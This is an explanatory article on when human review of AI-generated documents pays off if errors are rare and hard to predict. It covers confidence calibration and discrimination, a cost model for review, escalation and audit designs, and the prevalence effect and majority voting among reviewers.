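# Human review of AI outputs when errors are rare and hard to predict

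## What makes an AI error unpredictable, and the ways people review AI output

Organisations that use AI to draft, classify or decide often have a person check the output before it takes effect. Suppose a company uses a language model to draft 10,000 documents a month, and 1% of them, or 100, contain a mistake that matters. Those 100 read as fluently as the rest, and nothing in the text shows which they are. The company has to decide which documents a person should read, and it needs a realistic idea of what that person will find.

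*Average accuracy*, the share of all outputs that are right, is 99% here. It describes the whole batch, so a reviewer can't use it to judge whether a particular document is right. An *unpredictable error* is a wrong output that neither the system nor the reviewer can distinguish from the right ones before someone compares the document with the right source. The error may be easy to see in that comparison, but nobody can tell in advance which document to compare.

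A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. A *false override* occurs when the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Because correct documents outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, even infrequent false overrides can do damage. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% removes 60 of the month's 100 errors. If that reviewer also makes 1% of the 9,900 correct documents wrong, this adds 99 errors, and the month ends with 139. These rates are hypothetical, but whether review is worthwhile depends on both of them, as well as on the cost of an error and of the reviewer's time.

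Reviewers also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues in a discussion of hiring software. The definition covers omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found that correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6%. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people on an annotation task corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort.

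However, the term does not fit every missed error. A reviewer who approves a plausible but incorrect document with no source to compare it with has not necessarily shown any bias. Access to the source might help that reviewer, but more vigilance will not.

### Predictable by whom, and from what

Some AI errors are easier to predict than others. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. For one system, the success of a trip depends largely on how winding the road is, so a forecaster who knows the route can predict the outcome well. For another, it depends largely on fog. For two more, the forecaster needs to know both, and for the last two, neither fact helps much.

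The paper's formal definition builds the observer in. Fix a family of predictors $\mathcal{F}_b$ with a limited budget $b$ of data, computing power and the like. For a case $i$, a system $s$ and a user $u$, each predictor $\hat{p}$ gives a probability that the output will be right, and a scoring rule $S$ penalises the forecast according to the actual result $v$. Unpredictability is the smallest average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach:

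$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\big[\, S(\hat{p}(V \mid i,s,u),\, v) \,\big]$$

The same errors can become more predictable with more informative features or a bigger budget. This measure can mislead when errors are rare. If the penalty is squared error, a forecaster who gives every document in the example a 99% chance of being right scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0. Yet the forecaster hasn't identified any of the wrong documents, and the company already knew that most of the batch would be fine.

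Whether an AI error is predictable can depend on what the observer can see. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked a language model whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. The model answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. Nothing in the reporting clause suggests that the word has a narrow meaning, so a person or machine with only that clause could not predict the error, though it would be obvious to a lawyer with Exhibit A open. This situation is not unusual, because many systems show the model only a few retrieved passages. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments, only 29% to 44% of the passage sets included the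 relevant definition.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists three possible predictors of errors: people, a separate model, and the AI system itself. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that even scaled-up models had no level of difficulty at which they made no errors, so people can't safely relax on easy cases. Separate models are more promising. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by the demands they make and uses the ratings to predict success on new tasks and benchmarks. Wu and Xiao also got a small model to rank questions by how likely a larger one was to fail, but the small model needed the answer key, which reviewers don't have. The system's own confidence is usually the easiest signal to obtain.

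### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can succeed or fail in two separate ways. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right: of the outputs that carry 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks wrong outputs apart from right ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Draw one right output and one wrong output at random, with confidences $C^{+}$ and $C^{-}$. Then, in the form that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives,

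$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

A value of 1 means that every right output outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance.

If the drafting system labels all 10,000 documents "99% confident," its calibration is perfect, because 99% of them are right. But the right and wrong documents all have the same score, so the first term of the formula is 0, the second is one half, and AUROC is 0.5. No confidence threshold can separate the errors from the correct documents. If the company sends a reviewer everything below 98% confidence, the reviewer gets nothing, and if it raises the threshold to 99.5%, the reviewer gets all 10,000.

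Rescaling the scores does not fix this. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an adjustment that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) describes calibration as the fixable part and discrimination as the hard part.

Something close to the constant score exists in practice. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.47. The model got most of those questions wrong, so its calibration was terrible, and the audit is no evidence about systems that rarely err. A classifier using fifteen features visible to users, such as length, hedging and readability, barely distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. Asking each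 question five times and measuring disagreement worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on arithmetic problems.

Asking a model the same question again helps catch errors when its wrong answers vary, but many do not. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined *confident errors*, meaning wrong outputs with confidence high enough to pass a threshold. In models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, 68.4% of these errors repeated the same invented name across ten fresh attempts. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 on the raw models and 0.51, about chance level, on the post-trained ones.

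Wu and Xiao found the same weakness when a document gave a common word a special meaning. Disagreement across ten answers scored 0.56, and stated confidence scored 0.46. When Jev, a model designed to report its own confidence, was given a short explanation of the term, the AUROC of its confidence on contract questions rose from 0.636 to 0.868. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that a poor confidence score can become useful when the system sees more of the source.

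Newer models have not solved the ranking problem on every kind of task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on a customer-service benchmark but not on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

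A buyer who looks only at accuracy can't tell how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

High accuracy also makes discrimination hard to measure. In Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, the language model GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 examination questions correctly, and one error is far too few to show whether low confidence goes with error. The company in the example would have to check about 10,000 documents thoroughly to find 100 errors on which to test a score.

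### From control rooms to language models

People struggled to monitor machines that rarely fail long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring properly once a system has run acceptably for a long time, and making them keep a log helps little, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task", and added that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because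 its operators get so little practice. IEEE Spectrum's *Are We Automating Ourselves Into a Corner* traces the later research from aircraft to other transport, and then to weather forecasting and health care. *Black Box Warning* applies the lessons from aviation to doctors who consult language models about infectious diseases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply them to AI agents, whose users approve so many steps that they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

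Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare abnormalities, but this advice does not transfer well to unpredictable AI errors. Such alarms are often possible in an industrial plant because a pressure or temperature leaves its normal range. An unpredictable error has, by definition, no known signal that could trigger an alarm.

### Four arrangements and what they ask of the person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). Their role is to watch for anomalies, guard against automation bias and override the system where necessary. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks give little guidance on whether a person can realistically do this at each decision. Whether they can depends a good deal on which outputs they see and in what form.

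The simplest approach is to review every output. In the example, one person, or more likely a team, reads all 10,000 documents, which takes over 800 hours a month at five minutes each. Someone reads every document that contains an unpredictable error, but they have to stay alert through about 99 sound documents for each faulty one. People miss more targets when targets become rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that, as a result, the cost of verifying an AI's output can go up as the AI improves.

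*Selective escalation* sends only some outputs to a person, chosen by a rule or a score, and lets the rest through. *Coverage* is the share of cases the AI handles without a person. Madrid-García and colleagues tried a simple version with Jev on the Spanish examination questions, accepting answers with at least 90% probability and deferring the others. Jev got 12 of the 172 questions wrong. The rule accepted 130 answers, a coverage of 76%, and 2 of those were wrong, so the 42 deferred questions contained 10 of the 12 errors. About one in four deferred answers was wrong, compared with one in fourteen overall, which makes reviewing them a much better use of a person's time. On harder diagnostic cases, the same cut-off accepted 13 of 52 answers, and 2 of those were wrong. With selective escalation, the reviewer has to judge the doubtful cases well, and the organisation has to accept that nobody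 will check the confident errors.

Under *abstention*, the AI withholds its answer on a case and leaves the decision to a person. The choice of cases may depend on the same score, in which case confident errors get through here too. But the person has no draft to defer to, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree more readily with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. However, the person must do the whole task from the beginning, on the cases that were hardest for the AI, with skills that Bainbridge would expect to fade if the AI handles all the others.

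A *random audit* does not use scores. The organisation draws an *audit sample*, a random selection that includes outputs it did not escalate, and has someone check each one thoroughly against the sources. This takes patience and expertise on a small number of documents, rather than the stamina needed to review all of them. An audit removes very few errors, since a sample of 300 documents would contain about 3 of the month's 100 errors, and about one such sample in twenty would contain none. It is useful for estimating the error rate without relying on anyone's ability to predict errors. It therefore works well alongside escalation or abstention, because the organisation can sample the outputs that went through without review and directly estimate how many confident errors they contain.

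## Deciding whether review is still worth its cost

At an error rate of 1%, paying someone to read all of the company's 10,000 documents a month can save much more money than it costs. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the same review can lose money. The error rate at which review stops paying for itself depends on how much an error costs, what the reviewer charges, and how often the reviewer is right.

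### The value of reviewing one output

Let $p$ be the AI's error rate and $L$ the loss from an error that nobody corrects. Without review, the expected loss on each document is $pL$. With review, an error survives only if the reviewer misses it, so this loss falls to $p(1-d)L$, where $d$ is the catch rate. But the reviewer's time costs $c$ per document, and false overrides spoil a share $f$ of the correct outputs, at a loss of $M$ each time. The expected total with review is therefore $p(1-d)L + (1-p)fM + c$. Subtracting that from $pL$ gives the net value of reviewing one output:

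$$V = p\,d\,L - (1-p)\,f\,M - c$$

Suppose a review costs $10 and catches half of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $5,000. The reviewer also spoils 2 of every 1,000 correct documents, which costs only $500 each because the needless changes are usually minor. At an error rate of 1%, each review prevents $25 of expected loss, causes about $1 of new loss and costs $10. The company gains about $14 a document, or about $140,000 over the month. At an error rate of 0.1%, each review prevents only $2.50 of expected loss while the other two amounts hardly change, so the company loses about $8.50 on each document it reviews.

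Setting $V$ to zero gives the break-even error rate:

$$p^{*} = \frac{c + fM}{dL + fM} = \frac{10 + 1}{2{,}500 + 1} \approx 0.44\%$$

A larger $L$ lowers the break-even error rate almost in proportion. If an uncaught error costs $50,000, review pays for itself as long as the error rate is above about 0.044%, or one document in 2,300. If it costs $1,000, the error rate has to be above 2.2%. A company whose AI makes one error in a thousand should still pay for this reviewer if an uncaught error costs more than about $22,000.

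The 50% catch rate is an assumption, and measured rates vary widely. The rate may fall as the AI improves, because of the prevalence effect. At a catch rate of 30%, the break-even error rate rises from 0.44% to 0.73%. So a company that measured its reviewers only when errors were common may keep paying for review after it has stopped being worthwhile.

The cost of a review also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that reviewers can be thorough only while the total time the outputs need fits within their available hours. Beyond that, they leave some outputs unread or give all of them less attention. The paper cites evidence that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity, when promotions left them fewer hours per application. If a team is already fully occupied, reviewing one more document means missing more errors in the others.

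### What an average error rate hides

The formula uses a single value for each quantity, but these values vary between documents. Suppose 9,900 of the month's documents are routine, where an error costs $1,000, and 100 are major contracts, where an error costs $401,000. The average loss from an error is still $5,000, and at a 1% error rate the company still gains about $140,000 by reviewing everything. But it loses about $6 on each routine document it reviews and gains about $1,994 on each contract. If it reviewed only the contracts, it would gain about $199,000. It can do this without predicting which documents contain errors, because it knows the size of each contract in advance.

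Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score for a related reason. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could get a good average. In their customer-service tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Severe violations were rare, but that is reassuring only if $L$ is not enormous.

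Error rates also differ between groups of documents. At an average error rate of 0.3%, the company would stop reviewing. But if 9,500 documents have an error rate of 0.1% and the other 500, perhaps those under an unfamiliar legal system, have a rate of 4.1%, each review in the smaller group still gains about $92. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* similarly found that accuracy was close to the ceiling overall, but errors were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian reasoning or involved science that was still changing.

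The models in that study came from different families, yet on the hardest questions they gave identical wrong answers. A single system can also repeat one misunderstanding, putting the same wrong clause into hundreds of documents. The expected number of errors may be no higher than if they were scattered, but the company gets either almost none or a great many at once. Finding one case is then worth more, because the reviewer can search for the rest. If the fault is in 100 of the 10,000 documents and a reader notices it half the time, reading 500 documents at random costs $5,000 and gives about a 92% chance of finding it. Most of the other 9,500 readings would add very little. The 92% figure assumes that each reading is an independent chance to notice the fault. If the reviewers share the misunderstanding, they will miss it every time.

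An error rate measured in a test may not hold for other inputs or conditions. Databases move and formats change after launch, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time. They also found that rewording the same instruction changed many models' results. One run may be a poor guide even when nothing has been deliberately changed. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed outright on other runs. A complete failure is easy to notice, so it is not an unpredictable error in the sense used here, but someone who had seen only one good run would have had no reason to expect it.

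The test's answer key may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because the other 24 had flaws such as incorrect answers or ambiguous instructions. That is an extreme case, but if the AI and the answer key are each wrong on 1% of the tasks, the measured $p$ could be twice the true one.

### How well people can tell where a model will fail

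If people knew which documents the AI was likely to get wrong, they could review only those. They would naturally judge by how hard the task would be for a person, which was somewhat useful with older models. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues rated tasks in five domains, from addition to science questions, by how often people expected other people to fail. They then tested 32 models from three families. Accuracy fell as the tasks became harder for people. But no model in the LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even on the simplest tasks, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on the medium and hard ones.

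*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) found no relationship between how many people failed each of 414 school mathematics problems and whether ChatGPT 3.5 solved it. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. Participants who had to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on problems that were hard for people.

That expectation led to bad decisions about delegation. In another of their experiments, people did better than the AI on one set of problems (78% against 66%) and much worse on a second (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to use the AI only on the second. After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of participants still gave both sets to the AI when it was presented as humanlike, with a name and a typing effect, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain "black box". A manager could make the same mistake with review by waiving checks on simple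 contracts after seeing the AI handle difficult ones.

These models are long out of date, but work from the past year also finds that human difficulty is a weak guide on many tasks. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance examination, using error rates from hundreds of thousands of candidates. Those error rates explained 27% of the variation in average model accuracy between questions when the models answered at once, and 18% when they could reason at length first. Part of the drop may be because some models made so few errors that there was little variation left to explain, as the best model got 99.4% right.

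Park and colleagues also found that models with similar scores can differ in where they improve. With extra reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught up with people mainly on the questions candidates found hardest, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, improved mainly on the easy ones. Reasoning also made some models miss easy questions. One model got 11 of 204 wrong that it had answered correctly without reasoning. A team that has learned where one version of a model tends to fail may have to learn this again after an upgrade.

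Other recent comparisons range from no relationship to a fairly strong one:

| Source | Task | Relationship between human and model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) | Examination questions | In one subject area, over 90% of models solved 70.4% of the questions in the hardest third for people; partial agreement on SAT mathematics |
| *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) | Deliberately obscured computer code | Correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30 for reasoning models; none for other models |
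| *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) | Predicting physical events in videos | Correlation of 0.38 |
| *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) | Inferring the best explanation | Correlation of 0.67 |

The last result is an exception. People averaged 78.8% across its 160 questions, but only 48.7% on those that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, which is about what they would get by guessing. A reviewer could therefore have used difficulty to predict many of the errors, but would probably have struggled to correct them unaided. When people and models find different questions hard, a reviewer may be able to recognise an error but has little idea where to look for it.

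Automated predictors do better than human intuition in some settings. One classifier uses the demand ratings from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026). Averaged over 15 models, its AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Predicting from average accuracy alone gives 0.5. The drop on new benchmarks matters because a company's own documents may be unlike anything in the training data.

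Errors can also become harder to predict as a model improves. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model's answer would be right before it wrote anything. Increasing the reasoning effort of the open model GPT-OSS-20B raised its accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of the simplest probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so much of the information was still there in a form the simplest probe couldn't use. The correlation between difficulty for the model, as estimated by the probe, and difficulty for humans also fell, from about 0.65 to 0.45.

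An outside predictor doesn't need access to the model's internals. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models about their confidence 20 times per question. On three of six benchmarks, basic classifiers that used only surface features of the text predicted as well as or better than the models' reported confidence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that models' errors generally became less consistent across attempts the longer they reasoned, which is a little encouraging for checks that ask a model the same question several times.

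People and programs can therefore predict some failures of current models, but the evidence comes mostly from systems that fail often. The most accurate model in the General Scales study was wrong 16% of the time, and the best setting that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested on mathematics was wrong 8% of the time. Neither result shows that the same methods would find the errors of a system that is wrong only 1% of the time.

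### When the AI is better than its reviewer

So far, the case against review has been that it costs too much. There is a more serious one, which is that false overrides can make review harmful even if the reviewer works for nothing. In the running example this happens once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.4%:

| AI error rate | Errors in 10,000 documents before review | Errors after review | Value per document before paying the reviewer | Net value per document |
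|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100 | 70 | +$24.01 | +$14.01 |
| 0.44% | 44 | 42 | +$10.00 | about $0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 25 | +$1.50 | −$8.50 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 20 or 21 | −$0.75 | −$10.75 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer corrects 5 of the 10 errors and introduces 20 new ones. The reviewer hasn't changed since the error rate was 1%, but with so few errors left to correct, four of every five changes are now mistakes, compared with fewer than three in ten before. The changes are still worth $1.50 a document because each AI error costs ten times as much as a false override. If the two cost the same, the reviewer's changes would lose money as well as add errors.

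In general, free review does more harm than good when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{fM}{dL}$$

Suppose a reviewer decides every yes-or-no case afresh, is wrong with probability $q$ whatever the AI answered, and the reviewer's answer is always final. This reviewer corrects a share $1-q$ of the AI's errors and makes a share $q$ of its correct answers wrong. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the inequality reduces to $p < q$. The final error rate is the reviewer's own, so a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time raises an AI's 1% error rate to 5%.

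A person may do better by considering the AI's answer along with other evidence, but people often combine the two badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models one way this happens. A person and an AI each draw on part of the evidence, and some of that evidence is shared. The person treats the AI's estimate as independent confirmation and so counts the shared evidence twice. The net effect of the advice is the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it, and the penalty can be large enough that the advice leaves the person worse off.

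To see how this can favour automation, let $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the prior knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With squared error as the loss, the model implies that a person who double-counts has an expected loss of

$$\frac{T + 2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}, \qquad T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A$$

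and the AI alone has a loss of $1/(\tau_0 + \tau_A)$. Suppose the AI has four times as much evidence as the person, a fifth of it shared, so that $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$, $\tau_A = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The person alone has a loss of 0.500, and the AI's help cuts this to 0.211. But the AI alone has a loss of 0.200. A person who combined the two estimates perfectly would get to 0.198, so even flawless use of the person's evidence would have gained only 1%.

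Amin and colleagues conclude that full automation eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it. When the overlap is high, the best arrangement changes directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone, with no stage at which the person should decide with the AI's help. The model is simplified, but experiments also support the pattern. A meta-analysis found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

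This argument is strong when the reviewer has only the material the AI already had and is not especially good at judging it, but much weaker when the reviewer has new evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but if the two rely on independent evidence, two flags raise it to 83.1%. Similarly, a reviewer with Exhibit A open can find the trademark error from the first section even if the AI is better at legal work. In the formula, new evidence raises $d$ and lowers $f$. However, if the company can give Exhibit A to the reviewer, it can usually give it to the AI too, which may be a better use of money than review.

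Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI makes $c$ very small, but the formula still applies, and the smaller $c$ does not reduce false overrides. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six leading models to judge whether an AI agent's long run of work had succeeded. All six were biased, and the biases ranged from flagging many correct runs to letting real failures through. The second AI may also miss the same things as the first. In the video experiments in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, the overlap between two models' errors averaged 0.41, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of errors, compared with 0.26 between models and people. People may therefore still notice errors that a second model would miss, even if they are less accurate overall.

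*Flow-by-Flow* raises a different objection to automation, arguing that the absolute number of failures is what matters where errors can do severe or irreversible harm. With $N$ outputs, $Np(1-d)$ errors get past the reviewers. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the company responds by producing 100,000 documents a month instead of 10,000. The AI now makes 200 errors a month, up from 100, even though review is no longer worth its cost on any single document. Whether this is a reason to keep reviewing depends on how the losses add up. If each error costs $5,000 however many there are, the per-document calculation still holds, and the extra documents presumably bring in extra revenue. But if the company could lose its licence over 200 errors when it would not over 100, $L$ rises with the total number of errors and the break-even rate falls.

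Full automation is therefore the better choice when the error rate is below break-even in every group of outputs the company can identify, no reviewer has useful evidence that the AI lacks, and no plausible error or repeated fault would be ruinous. The first condition is expensive to confirm. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.44%, the company would have to check about 680 randomly chosen documents thoroughly and find no errors. If an uncaught error costs $50,000, it would have to check about 6,800. It would also have to repeat these checks when the AI or the documents change, so a company that stops routine review will still need people who can recognise a wrong document.

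## Estimating how many errors a reviewer of every output will catch

The value of reviewing all 10,000 documents depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate, which the example has so far put at 50%. At a 1% error rate and a loss of $5,000 per error, each 10-point increase in the catch rate saves $5 a document, or $50,000 a month. The company could estimate the rate by giving its reviewers a small batch of documents with many known errors. That estimate would probably be too high, because people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

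### How rarity lowers the catch rate

Wolfe and colleagues first measured the prevalence effect in 2005 by having people search displays for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1 in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to reduce.

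Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists during their normal work at a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped in 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read contained a cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work, so those seven were visible to a careful reader.

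Besides the difference in rarity, the radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real.

A lower catch rate can come with fewer false alarms. When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, and they also stop searching sooner. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, separates this caution from a person's ability to tell bad cases from good ones. It measures the ability as

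$$s = z(d) - z(a)$$

where $d$ is the catch rate, $a$ is the share of sound cases that the person wrongly flags, and $z$ converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve. If rarity only made people more cautious, $d$ and $a$ would both fall and $s$ would stay the same. In the mammogram study, the catch rate fell from 88% to 70% while false alarms fell only from 27% to 20%, which takes $s$ from 1.79 to 1.37. This suggests that the radiologists became somewhat worse at the task as well as more cautious. The evidence for that is weak, though, since the change in false alarms was not statistically significant and an earlier laboratory study found no loss of ability. In any case, extra caution would save the company very little. False overrides cost it only about $1 a document, so even eliminating them would not make up for a fall of 10 points in the catch rate.

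Some misses happen only because the reviewer responds too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they make far fewer misses if they can correct a response afterwards. Letting reviewers reopen a document they have just approved would cost the company almost nothing, although it won't help a reviewer who never noticed the error.

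Each kind of error can also be much rarer than the overall error rate of 1%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the company's 100 monthly errors are split evenly among 20 kinds, each kind appears in only 0.05% of documents. Reviewers who have learned to look for wrong dates may find most of those but hardly ever notice a misread definition.

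These people were all looking at scenes or images. The effect may be smaller for someone who compares a contract with its source clause by clause, because they have less opportunity to stop early, but assuming that it disappears would be optimistic.

### Why a majority vote can make things worse

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data that Trueblood and colleagues published in 2021 to check whether adding reviewers would raise a low catch rate. Students had classified images of white blood cells as cancerous "blasts" or normal cells. They first practised with feedback, and before each block they were told what proportion of the cells would be blasts. When the proportion was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

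Epping and colleagues then randomly drew seven students' judgements of each image and took the majority answer. This reduced misses in nearly every condition, including the one where a quarter of the cells were blasts. But when 10% of the cells were blasts, the majority missed more of them than the average student did, and larger groups missed more.

The reason is easiest to see with three reviewers. Suppose each one misses an error with probability $m$, independently of the others. The majority misses it if two or all three of them do, which has probability

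$$m_3 = 3m^2(1-m) + m^3$$

If each of three reviewers misses 30% of errors, the majority misses 21.6%. At 50% the vote makes no difference, and at 70% the majority misses 78.4%. Voting makes the more likely individual outcome even more likely, so adding reviewers increases misses when each reviewer would miss more than half of the errors. If each reviewer misses 51.1%, the majority misses 51.6% with three reviewers and about 52.4% with seven.

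This applies to each error separately, so an average catch rate above 50% doesn't guarantee that voting will help with the worst ones. If 10% of reviewers miss an error through an occasional slip, a majority of three will miss it about 3% of the time. If the error looks right to nearly everyone and 90% of reviewers miss it, the majority will miss it 97% of the time, so voting doesn't help.

A company that can afford several reviewers should let any single objection trigger a closer check. If each reviewer independently catches half of the errors, two would catch 75% and three would catch 87.5%. In the running example, the second reviewer prevents another $12.50 of expected loss per document and costs another $10, for a net gain of $2.50. The third prevents only $6.25 for the same $10. Even the second reviewer's small gain depends on the two people missing different errors. If both expect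 errors to be rare and have the same gaps in their knowledge, they will often miss the same ones. Epping and colleagues had more success in a field experiment that changed the mix of cases on which workers received feedback.

### Reviewers who have seen a wrong answer

People in these search studies had to find targets in material that didn't come with an answer. A reviewer of AI output starts with an answer that is usually right, but a wrong one can lead them away from a conclusion they would have reached alone.

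Dratsch and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in an experiment with 27 radiologists reading mammograms, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a diagnostic category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

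The absence of a warning can also mislead people. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and its cases contained unusually many errors, but it is a reason to count omissions separately when estimating a catch rate, because a reviewer of a document with a missing clause sees nothing to object to.

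*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on what happens when a good AI system starts to fail. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 23% were experienced doctors. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but in the experiment it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

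In the first block, participants were right 81.5% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. In the middle two blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people who had not yet heard its advice. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, they were right 58.3% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so this is also their catch rate.

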